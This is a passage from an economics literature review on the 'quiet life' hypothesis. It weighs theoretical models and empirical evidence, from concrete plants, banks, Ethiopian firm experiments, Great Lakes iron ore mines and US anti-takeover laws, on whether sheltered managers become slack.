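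The monopoly could avoid the problem by paying a bonus only on profit above 100. Metcalf and Simpson reply that real contracts are often close to a fixed share. Officers and directors of American firms held an average of 21 per cent of the common stock in 1995, and shares pay their holders for existing profit as well as for any increase. In their model, an improvement adds less to profit as competition grows, at least when both firms make it. But competition still encourages innovation over a wide range of cases, because it makes motivating the manager so much cheaper.

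In *Product market competition and organizational slack under profit-target contracts*, Piccolo, D'Amato and Martina also model managers whose pay is tied to profit. They find that effort first rises with competition and then falls, as in Schmidt's simple case. They measure competition by how closely the firms' products resemble each other, so the pattern does not depend on measuring it by the number of rivals.

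Cuñat and Guadalupe studied the net effect of competition on executive pay in Britain. The pound rose sharply in 1996, which exposed manufacturers to more foreign competition, especially in industries that traded heavily with other countries. In data on 22,183 firms, directors' pay became more sensitive to performance where exposure was greater, and the fixed part of their pay fell. Ordinary workers' pay changed much less. In this case, the forces that strengthen incentives seem to have outweighed those that weaken them. But steeper pay is only indirect evidence about slack, because a manager who fears closure may work harder even if their pay stays the same.

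### When firms can enter and leave

In most industries the number of firms changes with the strength of competition. Raith (2003), in *Competition, Risk, and Managerial Incentives*, allowed for this by letting firms enter and leave freely. Suppose that twelve firms share a market of 1,200 units equally, and that each manager could cut the cost of a unit by 1. Each firm sells 100 units, so the saving is worth 100 to it. Then the products become closer substitutes, prices fall, and four firms leave because they can no longer cover their fixed costs. The other eight now sell 150 units each, so the same saving is worth 150, and their owners have reason to offer managers stronger incentives.

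According to Cuñat and Guadalupe, Raith's result is clear-cut because the four firms leave. Their departure restores the survivors' profits to their earlier level, and so removes the fall in profit that can discourage effort in Schmidt's model. A larger market also strengthens incentives, but cheaper entry weakens them. If cheaper entry raised the number of firms to fifteen, each would sell only 80 units and gain only 80 from the saving.

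This makes the Herfindahl index an unreliable measure of competition. Twelve equal firms give an index of 833, eight give 1,250 and fifteen give 667. In the example, tougher competition raises both the index and the reward for effort, while easier entry lowers both. A researcher who took a high index to mean weak competition would conclude that shelter from competition makes managers work harder. Raith also found that closer competition makes each firm's profits more volatile, so the managers with the strongest incentives tend to work for the riskiest firms.

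Later models qualify these results. In *Product Market Competition, Managerial Compensation, and Firm Size in Market Equilibrium*, managers' pay again rises with the cost of entry, but closer substitutes raise pay only in firms above a certain size and lower it in small ones. Dam and Robinson-Cortés (2020) modeled established firms that foresee newcomers. The more newcomers, the stronger the incentives these firms give their managers, and the less slack they have. Easier entry could therefore have opposite effects depending on whether it divides the market among many small firms or leads a few established firms to expect newcomers.

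### Separating information from profit

Models of increased competition usually change several things at once. A new rival lets owners compare their manager's results with another firm's, and it also takes some of their customers. Ivars separates these two effects in a model where two firms each hire a manager who can work or shirk, and whose project can succeed or fail. Market information is how closely the two projects' results move together for reasons outside the managers' control. Market structure is the profit that each combination of results brings.

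The cheapest contract depends on how the two managers' results are related. If the results tend to move together, owners should pay a bonus only when their own manager succeeds and the rival's fails. If the results tend to move in opposite directions, owners should pay only when both managers succeed. If the results are unrelated, owners should ignore the rival's.

Suppose that effort costs a manager 1 and raises the chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent. If the manager's results are unrelated to a rival's, the owners must promise a bonus of 5 for success to make the effort worthwhile, which costs them 3 on average. Now suppose that the rival's manager works and that common shocks make it 10 percentage points more likely that both succeed, and 10 points more likely that both fail. A bonus of 12.50 for succeeding when the rival fails gives the manager the same incentive, but costs the owners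 only 1.75 on average because they seldom pay it.

Market structure determines whether the owners pay to motivate the manager. If success adds 10 to profit, effort adds 2 on average, so the contract is worth its cost of 1.75. If tougher competition cuts the value of success to 8, effort adds only 1.60, and the owners let the manager shirk even though the contract would still cost 1.75.

Better information can end a quiet life by itself. In the example, effort that adds 2 is worth paying for only when the rival's result is informative. Ivars therefore goes too far in concluding that the quiet life depends on whether effort is profitable for the owners and not on how well they can measure performance. But the model does explain how a firm can face strong competition, measure its manager's performance very well, and still tolerate slack.

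The table sets out what each model requires. Some entries in the last column are inferences from the models' assumptions.

| Model | What "more competition" means | Slack falls if | Slack may persist or grow if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell | A second firm with the same choice of techniques | Managers do not collude, and owners can punish a manager who falls behind | The firms use different techniques, or penalties are mild |
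| Golan and colleagues | Rivals that make a manager's actions harder to infer | No general condition | Effort becomes too expensive to induce |
| Hart | More owner-run firms | Costs move together, and managers want only a minimum income | Managers respond to money, as in Scharfstein's model |
| Hermalin | Any increase in competition | Executives expect to earn less, and want less ease when poorer | Competition raises their income |
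| Schmidt | More rivals | Fear of closure outweighs the loss of profit | Profits become too small to justify paying for effort |
| Metcalf and Simpson | Closer substitutes | Managers receive a fixed share of all profit | Owners can reward the improvement alone |
| Raith | Closer substitutes or a larger market | Firms can enter and leave freely | The change is cheaper entry |
| Ivars | A more productive rival | Relative pay becomes cheaper by more than the gain from effort falls | The gain from effort falls by more |

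## Are sheltered firms less productive?

Economists have repeatedly found that firms facing more competition produce more from the same inputs, as the quiet life hypothesis predicts. But this pattern could appear even if competition didn't make any manager work harder.

Suppose a town has three factories that make 80, 100 and 120 units per worker, for an average of 100. If competition puts the weakest out of business, the average rises to 110, although the other two have not changed. If competition instead leads all three to produce a tenth more per worker, they make 88, 110 and 132, and the average is again 110. Backus (2020), in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, calls the loss of weak firms a selection effect and the improvement of individual firms a treatment effect. A selection effect is not evidence either way about whether managers are slack.

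Productivity can also affect competition, since a well-run firm may win customers and discourage others from entering. Savagar (2024), in *Market concentration and productivity*, found that a larger share of workers in concentrated British industries are at high-productivity firms. This could make sheltered firms look efficient even if their managers are slack.

Even when competition makes a firm more productive, the gain need not come from reducing slack, because a firm under pressure may buy better machines or drop a sideline. To identify slack, a researcher has to show that a firm could have produced more with the methods and equipment it already had, and that its managers did not do so until someone pressed them.

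### Concrete plants

Backus separated two effects of competition in the American ready-mix concrete industry: making plants more productive (treatment) and driving out unproductive ones (selection). The data were about 7,400 plant observations from the 1982, 1987 and 1992 censuses. Wet concrete starts to harden in the truck, so plants serve only nearby building sites, which creates hundreds of separate markets for nearly the same product, some with much more competition than others. The census also recorded output in cubic yards. Most studies have to measure output by revenue, which can make a firm look productive because it charges high prices.

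Backus measured competition by the number of concrete plants per square mile. Because a very good plant might keep rivals away, Backus used building permits and local road spending to predict how many plants each market would support in the long run. Construction attracts concrete plants whether or not the existing ones are well run. A one-standard-deviation increase in competition, or a little over twice as many plants per square mile, raised productivity by about 4 per cent. Plant size did not explain the gain, since its apparent benefit vanished once Backus accounted for competition.

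About a third of the plants disappeared between one census and the next, so selection could have had a large effect. Backus's correction relies on owners learning how productive a plant is before they decide whether to close it. Whatever made the survivors in crowded markets unusually productive should therefore already show in their earlier productivity. Backus compared plants that had the same underlying productivity at the previous census, and counted only the remaining effect of competition as treatment. Of the 3.98 per cent gain, treatment accounted for 3.39 percentage points and selection for 0.34, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The other 0.25 came from more productive plants having larger shares of the market.

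The correction makes the strong assumption that owners' choices do not affect how a plant's underlying productivity develops. Backus also ran a test that does not need this assumption. In the three-factory example, closing the weakest factory leaves the best one at 120, while a general improvement raises it to 132. Among concrete plants, competition affected productivity about as much near the top of each market's range as near the bottom, which selection alone would not produce.

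The evidence that the gain came from reducing slack is much weaker. Plants in crowded markets used more hours of management and other non-production work for each hour of production work. Backus suggests that owners and managers there may learn from watching competitors, much as in Farrell's model. But these plants also earned more of their revenue from concrete, so they may have gained from specialising. Most of the evidence also comes from comparing different places. When Backus followed the same plants as competition around them changed, the estimate was similar but far too imprecise to be useful. The study provides good evidence that competition raises productivity inside plants, but it does not show that managers in less competitive markets were wasting anything.

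### British companies and Canadian leaders

Concrete is an unusually simple business, so the pattern may not hold in other industries. In *Competition and Corporate Performance* (1996), Stephen Nickell examined about 670 British companies. Those with more competitors or lower rents had significantly faster growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined. Nickell judged the earlier evidence weak and said these results gave "some support" to the idea that competition improves performance. He also suggested that competition might work through selection, with many firms trying and only the best surviving.

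Productivity growth is hard to use as a measure of slack. If managers waste a tenth of a firm's inputs every year, its productivity is a tenth lower than it could be, but it grows as fast as other firms' productivity. Slack slows growth only if the waste keeps increasing, for instance because managers put off adopting new methods. Even without slack, a sheltered firm may adopt fewer new methods because it has less to gain from them.

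A related study of about 580 British manufacturers, *What makes firms perform well?* (1996), comes closer to testing for slack because it includes pressure from investors. Productivity again grew faster in companies with lower rents, and also in those that owed more of their cash flow in interest or had a dominant outside shareholder from the financial sector. There was some evidence that debt or such a shareholder could substitute for competition. Lenders and large shareholders can press managers without changing the number of rivals, so this result fits Jensen's argument that debt restrains managers. These findings are only correlations, however, and a financial institution may choose to hold large stakes in companies it expects to improve.

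*The Impact of Competition Intensity on Labour Productivity Growth in Canada* (Statistics Canada, 2026) provides much broader evidence. It covers nearly all Canadian businesses with at least three employees from 2000 to 2019, with about 4.2 million observations. It compares growth in output per hour with several measures of competition, including the Herfindahl index and the margin between price and cost.

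The results differed by measure. Higher margins went with slower growth throughout. Growth at individual firms was fastest at a Herfindahl index of about 1,200 and declined above that, while growth for whole industries peaked at about 5,300. The researchers attribute the gap to business moving between firms. As an industry becomes more concentrated, its most productive firms may expand while weaker ones shrink or close, so the industry can improve even if the typical firm improves more slowly. This agrees with Savagar's finding for Britain. The paper also cites 2018 studies by Ganapati and by Peltzman, who found that more concentrated American industries had higher productivity and output growth.

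Weaker competition was associated with slower growth, especially among leaders, which the researchers defined as the most productive tenth of firms. Canadian margins rose by about 3 percentage points over the period. The researchers estimated that an increase of that size was associated with annual growth about 1.5 percentage points lower for leaders and about 1 point lower for other firms. A frontier AI developer without close rivals would probably be more like these leaders than like an average sheltered firm.

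However, the researchers describe their results as correlations, not proof of cause. They had to adjust revenue using industry-wide prices, so a firm that raised its own prices more than its competitors could count as a leader. About a third of leaders dropped out of the top tenth within a year, and some of those had probably just had an unusually good year. The researchers suggest that leaders under weak pressure turn from risky innovation to defending their market position. That might well slow their growth, but it doesn't fit the quiet life hypothesis, because the managers are working hard to keep rivals out.

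### Banks

Economists have tested the quiet life hypothesis by name mostly in banking. In the best-known test, *The Efficiency Cost Of Market Power In The Banking Industry* (1998), Berger and Hannan studied American commercial banks because these banks sell very similar products in many local markets that differ in concentration. They examined whether banks in concentrated markets had unnecessarily high costs, and whether those excess costs did more damage than the high prices economists usually blame on monopoly. Their companion article, *Using Efficiency Measures to Distinguish* (1997), reported support for the hypothesis, although the data did not fully agree with any of the theories it compared.

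These tests measure unnecessary costs, which are closer to slack than a productivity gap is. But they don't show why managers let costs rise. The working-paper version of *The Efficiency Cost of Market Power in the Banking Industry* mentions the quiet life and expense preference as possible reasons, and either could produce the same excess cost.

Later studies disagree about whether the excess cost exists. Maudos and Fernández de Guevara, in *The cost of market power in banking*, studied fifteen European Union countries from 1993 to 2002 and found that banks with more market power were more cost-efficient. They rejected the quiet life hypothesis, but estimated the social loss from market power at 0.54 per cent of the countries' GDP in 2002. Al-Jarrah and Gharaibeh (2009), in *The efficiency cost of market power in banking*, also rejected the hypothesis after finding that concentration had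 no significant effect on the efficiency of banks in Jordan from 2001 to 2005. By contrast, Eggoh studied 63 banks in seven West African countries from 2004 to 2016 and found that market power made them less efficient.

Managers may behave differently in these countries, but some of the disagreement could also come from how researchers measure market power. Suppose two banks charge 10 for the same service, which costs one of them 8 to provide and the other 7. Their margins are 20 and 30 per cent of the price. A researcher who treats the margin as market power will conclude that the more powerful bank is more efficient, although both banks may face the same competition. Using market concentration as the measure avoids this particular problem, but efficiency can still raise concentration.

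The bank studies therefore do not settle whether shelter from competition causes slack. A positive link between market power and efficiency does not rule out slack, because an efficient bank that grows large may waste some of its advantage and still have lower costs than its rivals. High costs in a concentrated market do not prove slack either, since they may have other causes.

### Experiments with firms in Ethiopia

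An experiment can avoid these problems by changing the competition some firms expect and comparing them with similar firms. Abebe, Caria and colleagues (2025), in *Competition and Management Upgrading*, ran several experiments with about a thousand firms in and around Addis Ababa. Ethiopia ranks second from the bottom among about 35 countries for the quality of its firms' management, so many of these firms could presumably gain from better management. Each experiment measured whether firms would invest in training.

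The first experiment protected firms against losing staff rather than customers. Firms may refuse to train managers because competitors can then hire them away. In 2019, Abebe and colleagues offered 598 firms subsidised courses for their middle managers, along with a bonus for each manager who took part. At some firms, managers would receive the bonus only if they stayed, while at others they would receive it regardless. Firms estimated that a trained manager's chance of leaving within two years was 31 per cent with the unconditional bonus and 20 per cent with the bonus for staying.

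The extra protection against poaching did not increase interest in training. About 21 per cent of firms nominated a manager when the bonus was unconditional and the subsidy covered half the fee. Making the bonus conditional on the manager staying lowered nominations by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, and an increase of more than about 3 points is unlikely given the margin of error. Raising the subsidy from 50 to 80 per cent did not increase nominations either. The theory that fear of poaching holds back training failed this test, but this was not a test of the quiet life hypothesis, which concerns competition for customers.

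The other experiments did test competition for customers. Abebe and colleagues offered firms a video course in marketing and asked how much they would pay for it. In 2022, each firm named the most it would pay before the economists drew a price at random. If the random price was no higher than the firm's offer, the firm bought the course at the random price. Managers had a reason to answer honestly, because a false answer could not get them a better price. In 2023 only some firms could buy the course, and in 2024 the question was hypothetical, which helps explain why the answers were so much higher.

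| Year | What the economists told the treated firms | Average offer from untreated firms | Estimated effect | Largest increase within the margin of error | Did firms expect more competition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Close competitors had received the course free | 257 birr (about 5 dollars) | −10 birr | 34% | No |
| 2023 | Many local firms had already had the offer of the course | 1,007 birr | −86 birr | About 50% | Yes, slightly |
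| 2024 | The government might let foreign firms import goods for sale | 2,261 birr | −343 birr | About 23% | Yes |

None of the three messages made firms willing to pay significantly more. Abebe and colleagues call their results "quite powerful", but that overstates what these three experiments show. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fairly large increase in what firms would pay, and in 2022 the treated firms did not expect their competitors to improve any more than the untreated firms did.

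The managers' view of competition may explain this. In a later survey, more than half said they were not worried about domestic competitors, and about 45 per cent expected their own profits to rise if a competitor improved its marketing or products. They often assumed that a better-managed rival would make something different. For example, a furniture maker that learns to sell expensive dining tables may stop making cheap desks, leaving those customers to the workshop next door. About nine in ten agreed that it is better to move away from competitors' practices than to follow them. Some also expected to copy a rival's ideas or hire its staff.

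If managers think this way, news of a stronger rival gives them little reason to invest. The theories about competition and slack would then apply only weakly, because they all assume that rivals can take a firm's customers, reduce its profits or make its manager look bad. The managers may be wrong about their markets, and Abebe and colleagues say that someone should check. But managers act on the competition they perceive, so they can feel safe even in a market with many firms.

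These results are evidence against the idea that a little more competition will reliably improve management. They are weaker evidence about severe competition, since the firms generally made profits and even those told about foreign imports felt fairly well protected. Buying a video course is also a narrow measure of effort. Among the same firms, two indicators of competition were correlated with better management, though not always significantly. A researcher who had seen only that correlation might have expected the experiments to succeed.

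### Iron ore mines in a crisis

The iron ore mines around the Great Lakes faced much stronger pressure. For nearly a century they had almost no competition in supplying the region's steelmakers, because ore from elsewhere cost too much to ship. In the late 1970s, Brazilian ore pellets would have cost over 20 per cent more in Chicago than local ones. Then steel production fell sharply in the United States and Europe, and the price of Brazilian ore fell with it. By the early 1980s, Brazilian pellets would have been more than 20 per cent cheaper.

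Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, found that Minnesota's pellet mines responded by more than doubling their output per hour between 1980 and 1987, after hardly any change during the 1970s. The closure of weaker mines explains very little of this improvement. In every year Schmitz examined, gains within mines that stayed open accounted for at least 73 per cent of the growth, and closures accounted for no more than 7 per cent.

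Better technology and skills do not explain much either. Technology in the mines improved only slightly, and investment was at a record low relative to output. The American steel industry modernised faster but raised output per hour by only 63 per cent, compared with 103 per cent for iron ore. In Canada, where Schmitz could also measure the use of materials and equipment, total factor productivity was 48 per cent higher in 1989 than in 1981. The mines were getting more from all their inputs, not just replacing workers with machines.

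Schmitz found that the main cause was the rules about who could do which job. Before the crisis, machine operators were not allowed to do simple repairs or even help the repair staff, who were themselves divided into nearly 30 job classifications. A machine with a minor fault stood idle until the right person arrived. At the largest Minnesota mine, about half of all employees were repair workers. After the mine relaxed the rules, it needed half as many employees to produce as much as before the crisis, and only a quarter of them were repair workers. This meant about 75% fewer repair workers and 25% fewer other employees.

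This is much better evidence of slack than a gap in average productivity, because Schmitz could identify the waste and show that the mines could do without it. It also answers part of Stigler's objection that economists mistake leisure for waste. The old rules gave some workers idle time, but they also left expensive machinery idle while furnaces and trucks kept burning fuel. Schmitz described this as wasted money.

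It is less clear that the managers were to blame. *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss, 2013) interprets the case with a model in which the mining companies and the unions divided the profits before Brazilian competition arrived. Schmitz suggested that the two sides may have failed to agree on how to share the savings from better rules, or may not have trusted each other to keep an agreement. Local towns could also have taxed away some of the gains. The quiet life hypothesis fits the case only if managers tolerated bad rules to avoid an argument they could have won. The crisis may have weakened the unions' resistance as much as it motivated the managers.

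The Minnesota mines competed with one another before the crisis, but this put little pressure on any of them. A new mine would have faced the same union and local taxes, and one that opened in the late 1970s adopted essentially the same labour contract. Owners would not have learned how badly the work rules were performing by comparing their mine with its neighbours, because the neighbours had the same rules. The number of mines and their market shares would therefore have been poor measures of how sheltered they were.

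A mine in Australia achieved similar gains without a crisis in its market. Australian iron ore producers faced little new competition in the 1980s, and the industry's productivity changed little. But in July 1986, the new owners of the Robe River mine abruptly imposed new work practices. The union's leaders and the regional government resisted, and the mine shut down several times, but within a few months the new managers had won on most points. Over the next five years, production rose by about 75 per cent and output per hour tripled. The managers reported that they could now meet their production targets with the existing equipment and put off moving to a new site. The pressure at Robe River came from owners, and the earlier managers could probably have made many of the same gains if they had been willing to face the resistance.

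## What happened when US managers were shielded from takeovers?

New owners ended the slack at the Robe River mine. Alchian and Kessel expected the mere threat of new owners to keep managers alert. In the 1980s, American investors known as corporate raiders posed that threat by buying companies with borrowed money, often against the wishes of managers who could expect to lose their jobs.

Between 1985 and 1991, 30 states passed business combination laws, which made hostile takeovers harder. The laws eased the pressure on managers without changing their firms' products, factories or customers, so economists had a rare chance to see what managers do when they feel safer.

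### How the laws worked

Raiders often planned to repay their loans by selling some of the company's assets, which a business combination law makes harder. Once an outsider's stake passes a set threshold, the law forbids mergers, asset sales and similar deals between the outsider and the company for three to five years, unless the board approved beforehand. If a raider borrowed at 10 per cent interest and planned to repay 500 million dollars immediately by selling a division, waiting five years to sell would add 250 million in interest. Because managers have a lot of influence over the board, the law gives them something close to a veto.

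Each state's law covers companies incorporated there (those with their legal home in the state), wherever their factories are. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) explain how this helps separate a law's effect from the local economy's. They give the example of two factories in New York State, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by a company incorporated in California. Delaware's 1988 law protected only the Delaware company's managers, although both factories faced the same local economy. If wages then rose by 5 per cent at the Delaware company's factory and by 4 per cent at the other, Bertrand and Mullainathan would attribute the extra 1 percentage point to the law.

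The comparison would fail if states had passed the laws because many of their companies were already in decline. But often a single company threatened with a takeover had pushed for the law. People called Arizona's the "Greyhound Bill" because executives of the bus company Greyhound had all but written it. Most other companies incorporated in Arizona probably got the protection by luck.

### Higher pay and fewer new plants

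Bertrand and Mullainathan matched census records of individual factories to the accounts of the companies that owned them. Their data covered 1976 to 1995 and contained about 224,000 yearly observations of factories.

| Outcome | Average in the data | Estimated change after a law |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay of production workers | $7.60 | Up 1.3% |
| Pay in head offices and other support offices | Not given | Up about 4% |
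| Number of staff in those offices | Not given | Up 8 to 11% |
| Chance that a firm closes or sells a plant in a given year | 9% | Down 2.5 percentage points |
| Chance that a plant is new to the firm in a given year | About 6.5% | Down 1.9 points |
| Plant's productivity rank in its industry, out of 100 | Not given | Down 1.3 places |
| Return on capital | 21% | Down 0.8 points |
| Size of the firm | About 12 plants | No clear change |

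Managers shielded from takeovers added fewer plants and got rid of fewer, so their factories grew older while their firms stayed about the same size. Construction of new plants fell as much as purchases of existing ones, so a decline in takeovers cannot explain the whole pattern. Because managers who wanted an empire would have used their new freedom to add plants, Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager would rather avoid hard decisions than build an empire. A manager has to confront a union and lay people off to close a plant, and has to find a good project and perhaps upset other managers to open one.

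Paying workers more is not necessarily slack, but productivity also fell once the laws kept raiders away, and the fall was largest two or more years after a law passed. Productivity should have risen if, as some economists had argued, workers who trust their managers invest more in skills that only their own firm can use. It should also have risen if, as others had argued, raiders push managers into showy short-term decisions.

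The head-office results fit the quiet life hypothesis less well. Williamson's theory of expense preference predicts the larger and better-paid office staff, which Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged as the one sign of active empire building they found. The evidence is also weaker, because the data on offices covered only four years and did not include their locations.

Two of the other results are weaker than they look in the table. The fall in return on capital shrank to 0.2 points and lost significance once Bertrand and Mullainathan allowed large and small plants to have different good and bad years. And in the year before a law passed, firms about to gain protection were 1.7 points more likely than usual to add a plant, though closures showed no similar jump. Bertrand and Mullainathan took comfort in the rise in new plants because it meant the decline had not started early, but it also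 means that these firms were already behaving differently from others, and some may have brought their new plants forward.

### Sheltered and competitive industries

These results concern pressure from owners, while the quiet life hypothesis is about pressure from competitors. In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, Giroud and Mueller (2009) connected the two by examining whether protection from takeovers did more harm in concentrated industries. They studied the same 30 laws, using the accounts of 10,960 companies.

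Their main measure was return on assets, which is operating profit before depreciation divided by total assets. It fell by 0.6 percentage points on average, from a typical level of 7.4 per cent. The size of the fall depended on the Herfindahl index. In percentage points, the estimated change was roughly

0.1 − 3.3 × (HHI ÷ 10,000)

Return on assets fell by 0.1 points in the least concentrated fifth of industries, where the index averaged 670, and by 1.5 points in the most concentrated fifth, where the index averaged 4,790.

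Overheads, wages and input costs followed the same pattern, rising after the laws only in concentrated industries. Capital spending, research and advertising spending, asset growth and acquisitions did not change significantly in either concentrated or competitive industries. Giroud and Mueller interpreted this as a quiet life, in which managers stop haggling with suppliers, unions and departments that want bigger budgets. That is plausible, but higher overheads would also fit a manager who likes having a large staff. The wage result is shaky because few companies reported their wage spending.

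Investors seem to have expected something similar. Giroud and Mueller measured how share prices moved over two days when newspapers first reported on 19 of the laws. Prices fell by 0.67 per cent in the most concentrated third of industries and did not change significantly in the least concentrated third. However, the gap between the two groups was only marginally significant. Takeovers may also be worth more to shareholders in concentrated industries, in which case prices there would fall further even if managers behaved no differently.

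This study comes closer to testing the hypothesis than most of the work on productivity, because the same law applied to sheltered and exposed firms at the same time. It suggests that managers become slack when neither owners nor competitors press them, and that either kind of pressure may be enough to prevent this. Nickell also found in British firms that debt or a dominant shareholder could partly substitute for competition. The usual doubts about the Herfindahl index apply, since Giroud and Mueller calculated it from listed American companies and ignored imports. They got similar results with a census index that included private firms, and slightly weaker ones when they measured import competition.

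### Did managers already have protection?

All of this assumes that the laws gave managers more protection from takeovers. Many legal scholars doubt it, because by then companies had a stronger defence, the poison pill. A pill gives every shareholder except the raider a right to new shares, usually once the raider's stake reaches a set size. If a raider owns 20 of a company's 100 shares and each of the other 80 shares brings its owner one more, the raider's stake drops from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. This dilution makes it prohibitively expensive to gain control by buying shares.

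A board can adopt a poison pill in a day, so even a company without one has what lawyers call a shadow pill. According to *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much* (Baker, 2023), the legal scholars Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan used this point in 2016 to challenge the whole line of research. They argued that a business combination law adds no meaningful protection beyond what the pill already provides. They also re-examined three influential studies and found that the results lost significance once they corrected errors in the data and design.

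The argument that poison pills made the business combination laws redundant is strongest for Delaware, where about half of Giroud and Mueller's companies were incorporated. Delaware's highest court upheld the pill in November 1985, more than two years before the state passed its law. If the pill had made that law redundant, the estimated effects should come mainly from companies incorporated in other states. Consistent with this, both Bertrand and Mullainathan and Giroud and Mueller found similar effects when they left out Delaware companies.

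Elsewhere, the legality of poison pills was less certain. *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2013) cites rulings against pills at companies from six states, including New York and New Jersey. Managers there had more reason to value a business combination law. But legislatures soon passed laws authorising pills too, and by Karpoff and Wittry's dates, eight states adopted both kinds of law on the same day. In those states, nobody can tell from the timing alone which law changed managers' behaviour.

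Karpoff and Wittry also found that many companies were already protected from takeovers before the business combination laws. Until June 1982, when the US Supreme Court struck down an Illinois statute, 38 states had earlier takeover laws that were even more protective. A study that starts in 1976 and treats every year before a business combination law as unprotected therefore misclassifies nearly half of the "before" period for many companies.

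To see how much the legal context matters, they estimated the effect of business combination laws on seven outcomes, first in the usual way and then with that context included. The context covered the earlier laws, four other kinds of state takeover law, two court rulings and the companies that had lobbied for protection.

| Outcome | Estimate in the usual way | Estimate with legal context | Still significant? |
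|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | −1.7 points | −0.7 points | No |
| Overheads, as a share of assets | +1.8 points | +1.2 points | Yes |
| Debt, as a share of assets | +2.3 points | +2.1 points | Yes |
| Growth of total assets | −4.4 points | −4.2 points | Yes |
| Cash, as a share of assets | −0.8 points | −0.5 points | No |
| Capital spending, as a share of assets | +0.3 points | +0.2 points | No |
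| Growth of plant and equipment | −1.6 points | −0.5 points | No |

Giroud and Mueller's main result, a lower return on assets, is no longer significant on average. Protected managers may still have been slack, because other forms of protection were still associated with lower returns. Return on assets was about 3 percentage points lower under the earlier laws, 2 points lower under laws that stripped a raider's shares of their votes, and 1 point lower where a law authorised poison pills. Karpoff and Wittry accept that protection may reduce profit, but they object that economists have attributed the combined effect of several laws to business combination laws alone.

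The three results that survived are hard to explain with a single motive. Slower growth is further evidence against empire building, and higher overheads fit either ease or a taste for staff. More debt fits neither, since Jensen's argument implies that managers who want freedom will avoid owing interest. An earlier study by Garvey and Hanka, which Bertrand and Mullainathan cite, found that protected companies reduced their debt.

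The fuller model's results also need caution. They imply that a law raised return on assets by 20 percentage points more at the 25 companies that had lobbied for their laws than at other companies. That is hard to believe when the average return was about 7 per cent, so the estimate probably reflects something besides the laws.

A simpler check supports the legal scholars. Among 2,045 companies that had their own takeover defences, business combination laws had no significant effect on any of the seven outcomes, even when the analysis left out the legal context. We would expect this if the laws added little to existing protection. But the data on defences came largely from lists of big companies, which might have reacted differently from smaller ones even without defences.

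Karpoff and Wittry hold that some antitakeover laws could still matter even though firms had the poison pill. According to Baker, they argue that using a pill has drawbacks for managers, who might therefore still prefer a law that protects them automatically. Managers who hesitate to use a pill may still have reason to fear a takeover.

### One experiment, 114 outcomes

The laws were convenient to study, so economists kept returning to them. In *Reusing Natural Experiments*, Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022) counted 114 different outcomes that researchers had tested, including patents, dividends and workplace safety. By the usual standard of evidence, about 5 in every 100 tests of a nonexistent effect will appear to find one, so testing more outcomes produces more false findings. When Heath and colleagues simulated state laws that had no effect, more than 20 of 293 outcomes still looked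 significant.

Heath and colleagues propose raising the standard for significance as the number of tests grows. Researchers usually call an estimate significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance. They would require at least about 2.5 times the standard error for the fifth outcome tested, 3 times for the twentieth and almost 3.5 times for the 114th. The original studies had reported 73 of the 114 outcomes as significant, and 28 of those passed the stricter test.

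The results that remain significant include those for white-collar pay, chief executives' pay, and the opening and closing of plants. These outcomes were among the first tested, which helped because Heath and colleagues ordered outcomes by date and set a lower bar for earlier ones. But the plant results would pass even as the 114th outcome, since Bertrand and Mullainathan's estimate for closures is about 8 times its standard error and the one for new plants is nearly 5 times. Their estimates for production workers' pay and for productivity are only about 2.6 times their standard errors, and would fail if economists had already tested ten other outcomes.

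Heath and colleagues did not retest Giroud and Mueller's main result, because they left out every estimate in which a law's effect depends on something else, such as how concentrated an industry is. Giroud and Mueller's estimate is almost 5 times its standard error, so it would have passed even the strictest threshold. But the standard errors may be too small. Baker cites Holger Spamann's point that more than half of public companies are incorporated in one state, Delaware. Thousands of companies that gained protection on the same day provide much less independent evidence than thousands of separate cases would.

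The laws had no statistically significant effect on any of the takeover outcomes, even by the ordinary standard. This result is awkward for the whole literature, which assumes that the laws reduced the threat of takeover. Giroud and Mueller had also found no significant drop in takeovers overall. They suggested that a law makes a takeover more expensive, but if managers then become slack, the company also becomes a more attractive target, and the two effects can cancel out. Their data fit this account, since takeovers became less likely only in the most competitive third of industries, where they found no sign of extra slack. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the assumption hard to test, because the number of takeovers could stay the same whether or not a law reduced the threat.

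### States that changed their laws at different times

Baker argues that the comparison itself was faulty, a problem that stricter standards cannot fix. New York passed its law in 1985 and Ohio in 1990. The usual method compares Ohio companies in 1990 with all companies whose legal position did not change that year, including New York's. If New York companies were then recovering from a decline caused by their own law, Ohio companies would seem to do worse even if Ohio's law had no effect. If New York companies were still declining, the comparison could hide real harm from Ohio's law.

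Baker started from the seven outcomes that Karpoff and Wittry had studied. Correcting the data for companies that had reincorporated in another state made little difference, so this error does not explain the earlier findings. Baker then tracked the gap between protected and unprotected companies year by year. If the laws had caused the gap, it should have opened after they passed, but the timing often did not fit. Using newer methods that avoid the faulty comparisons, Baker found little evidence that the laws had any material effect on companies.

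Baker also qualifies Karpoff and Wittry's conclusion. The effect on return on assets lost its significance when they added the legal context, but the estimates with and without it are too imprecise to show a difference, and the original estimate was already weak. It is therefore more accurate to say that the average fall in profitability was never well established than that the legal context explained it away.

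### What survives

The best-supported finding is that protected managers both opened and closed fewer plants. It comes from detailed records and passes a demanding statistical test. Karpoff and Wittry did not have those records, and the outcomes Baker took from their study do not include plants or wages. But Bertrand and Mullainathan compared states that adopted anti-takeover laws early with those that adopted them late, a method Baker criticises, so the finding needs retesting with newer methods. The finding that white-collar pay rose has similar support but is based on poorer data.

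The evidence that protection lowered profits on average is much weaker. The finding that overheads rose held up when the analysis accounted for legal context, but Baker's results cast doubt on it too.

Giroud and Mueller's contrast between sheltered and competitive industries is still the most relevant result for the quiet life hypothesis, and it is unsettled. Most firms in their data faced more competition than firms in the most concentrated industries, so an average effect near zero could hide a real effect in those industries. But the contrast relies on the same laws and comparisons over time, so it can't be more reliable than that method. I would treat it as some evidence that competition and owners can substitute for each other, but as very little evidence of how much profit a sheltered firm would waste.

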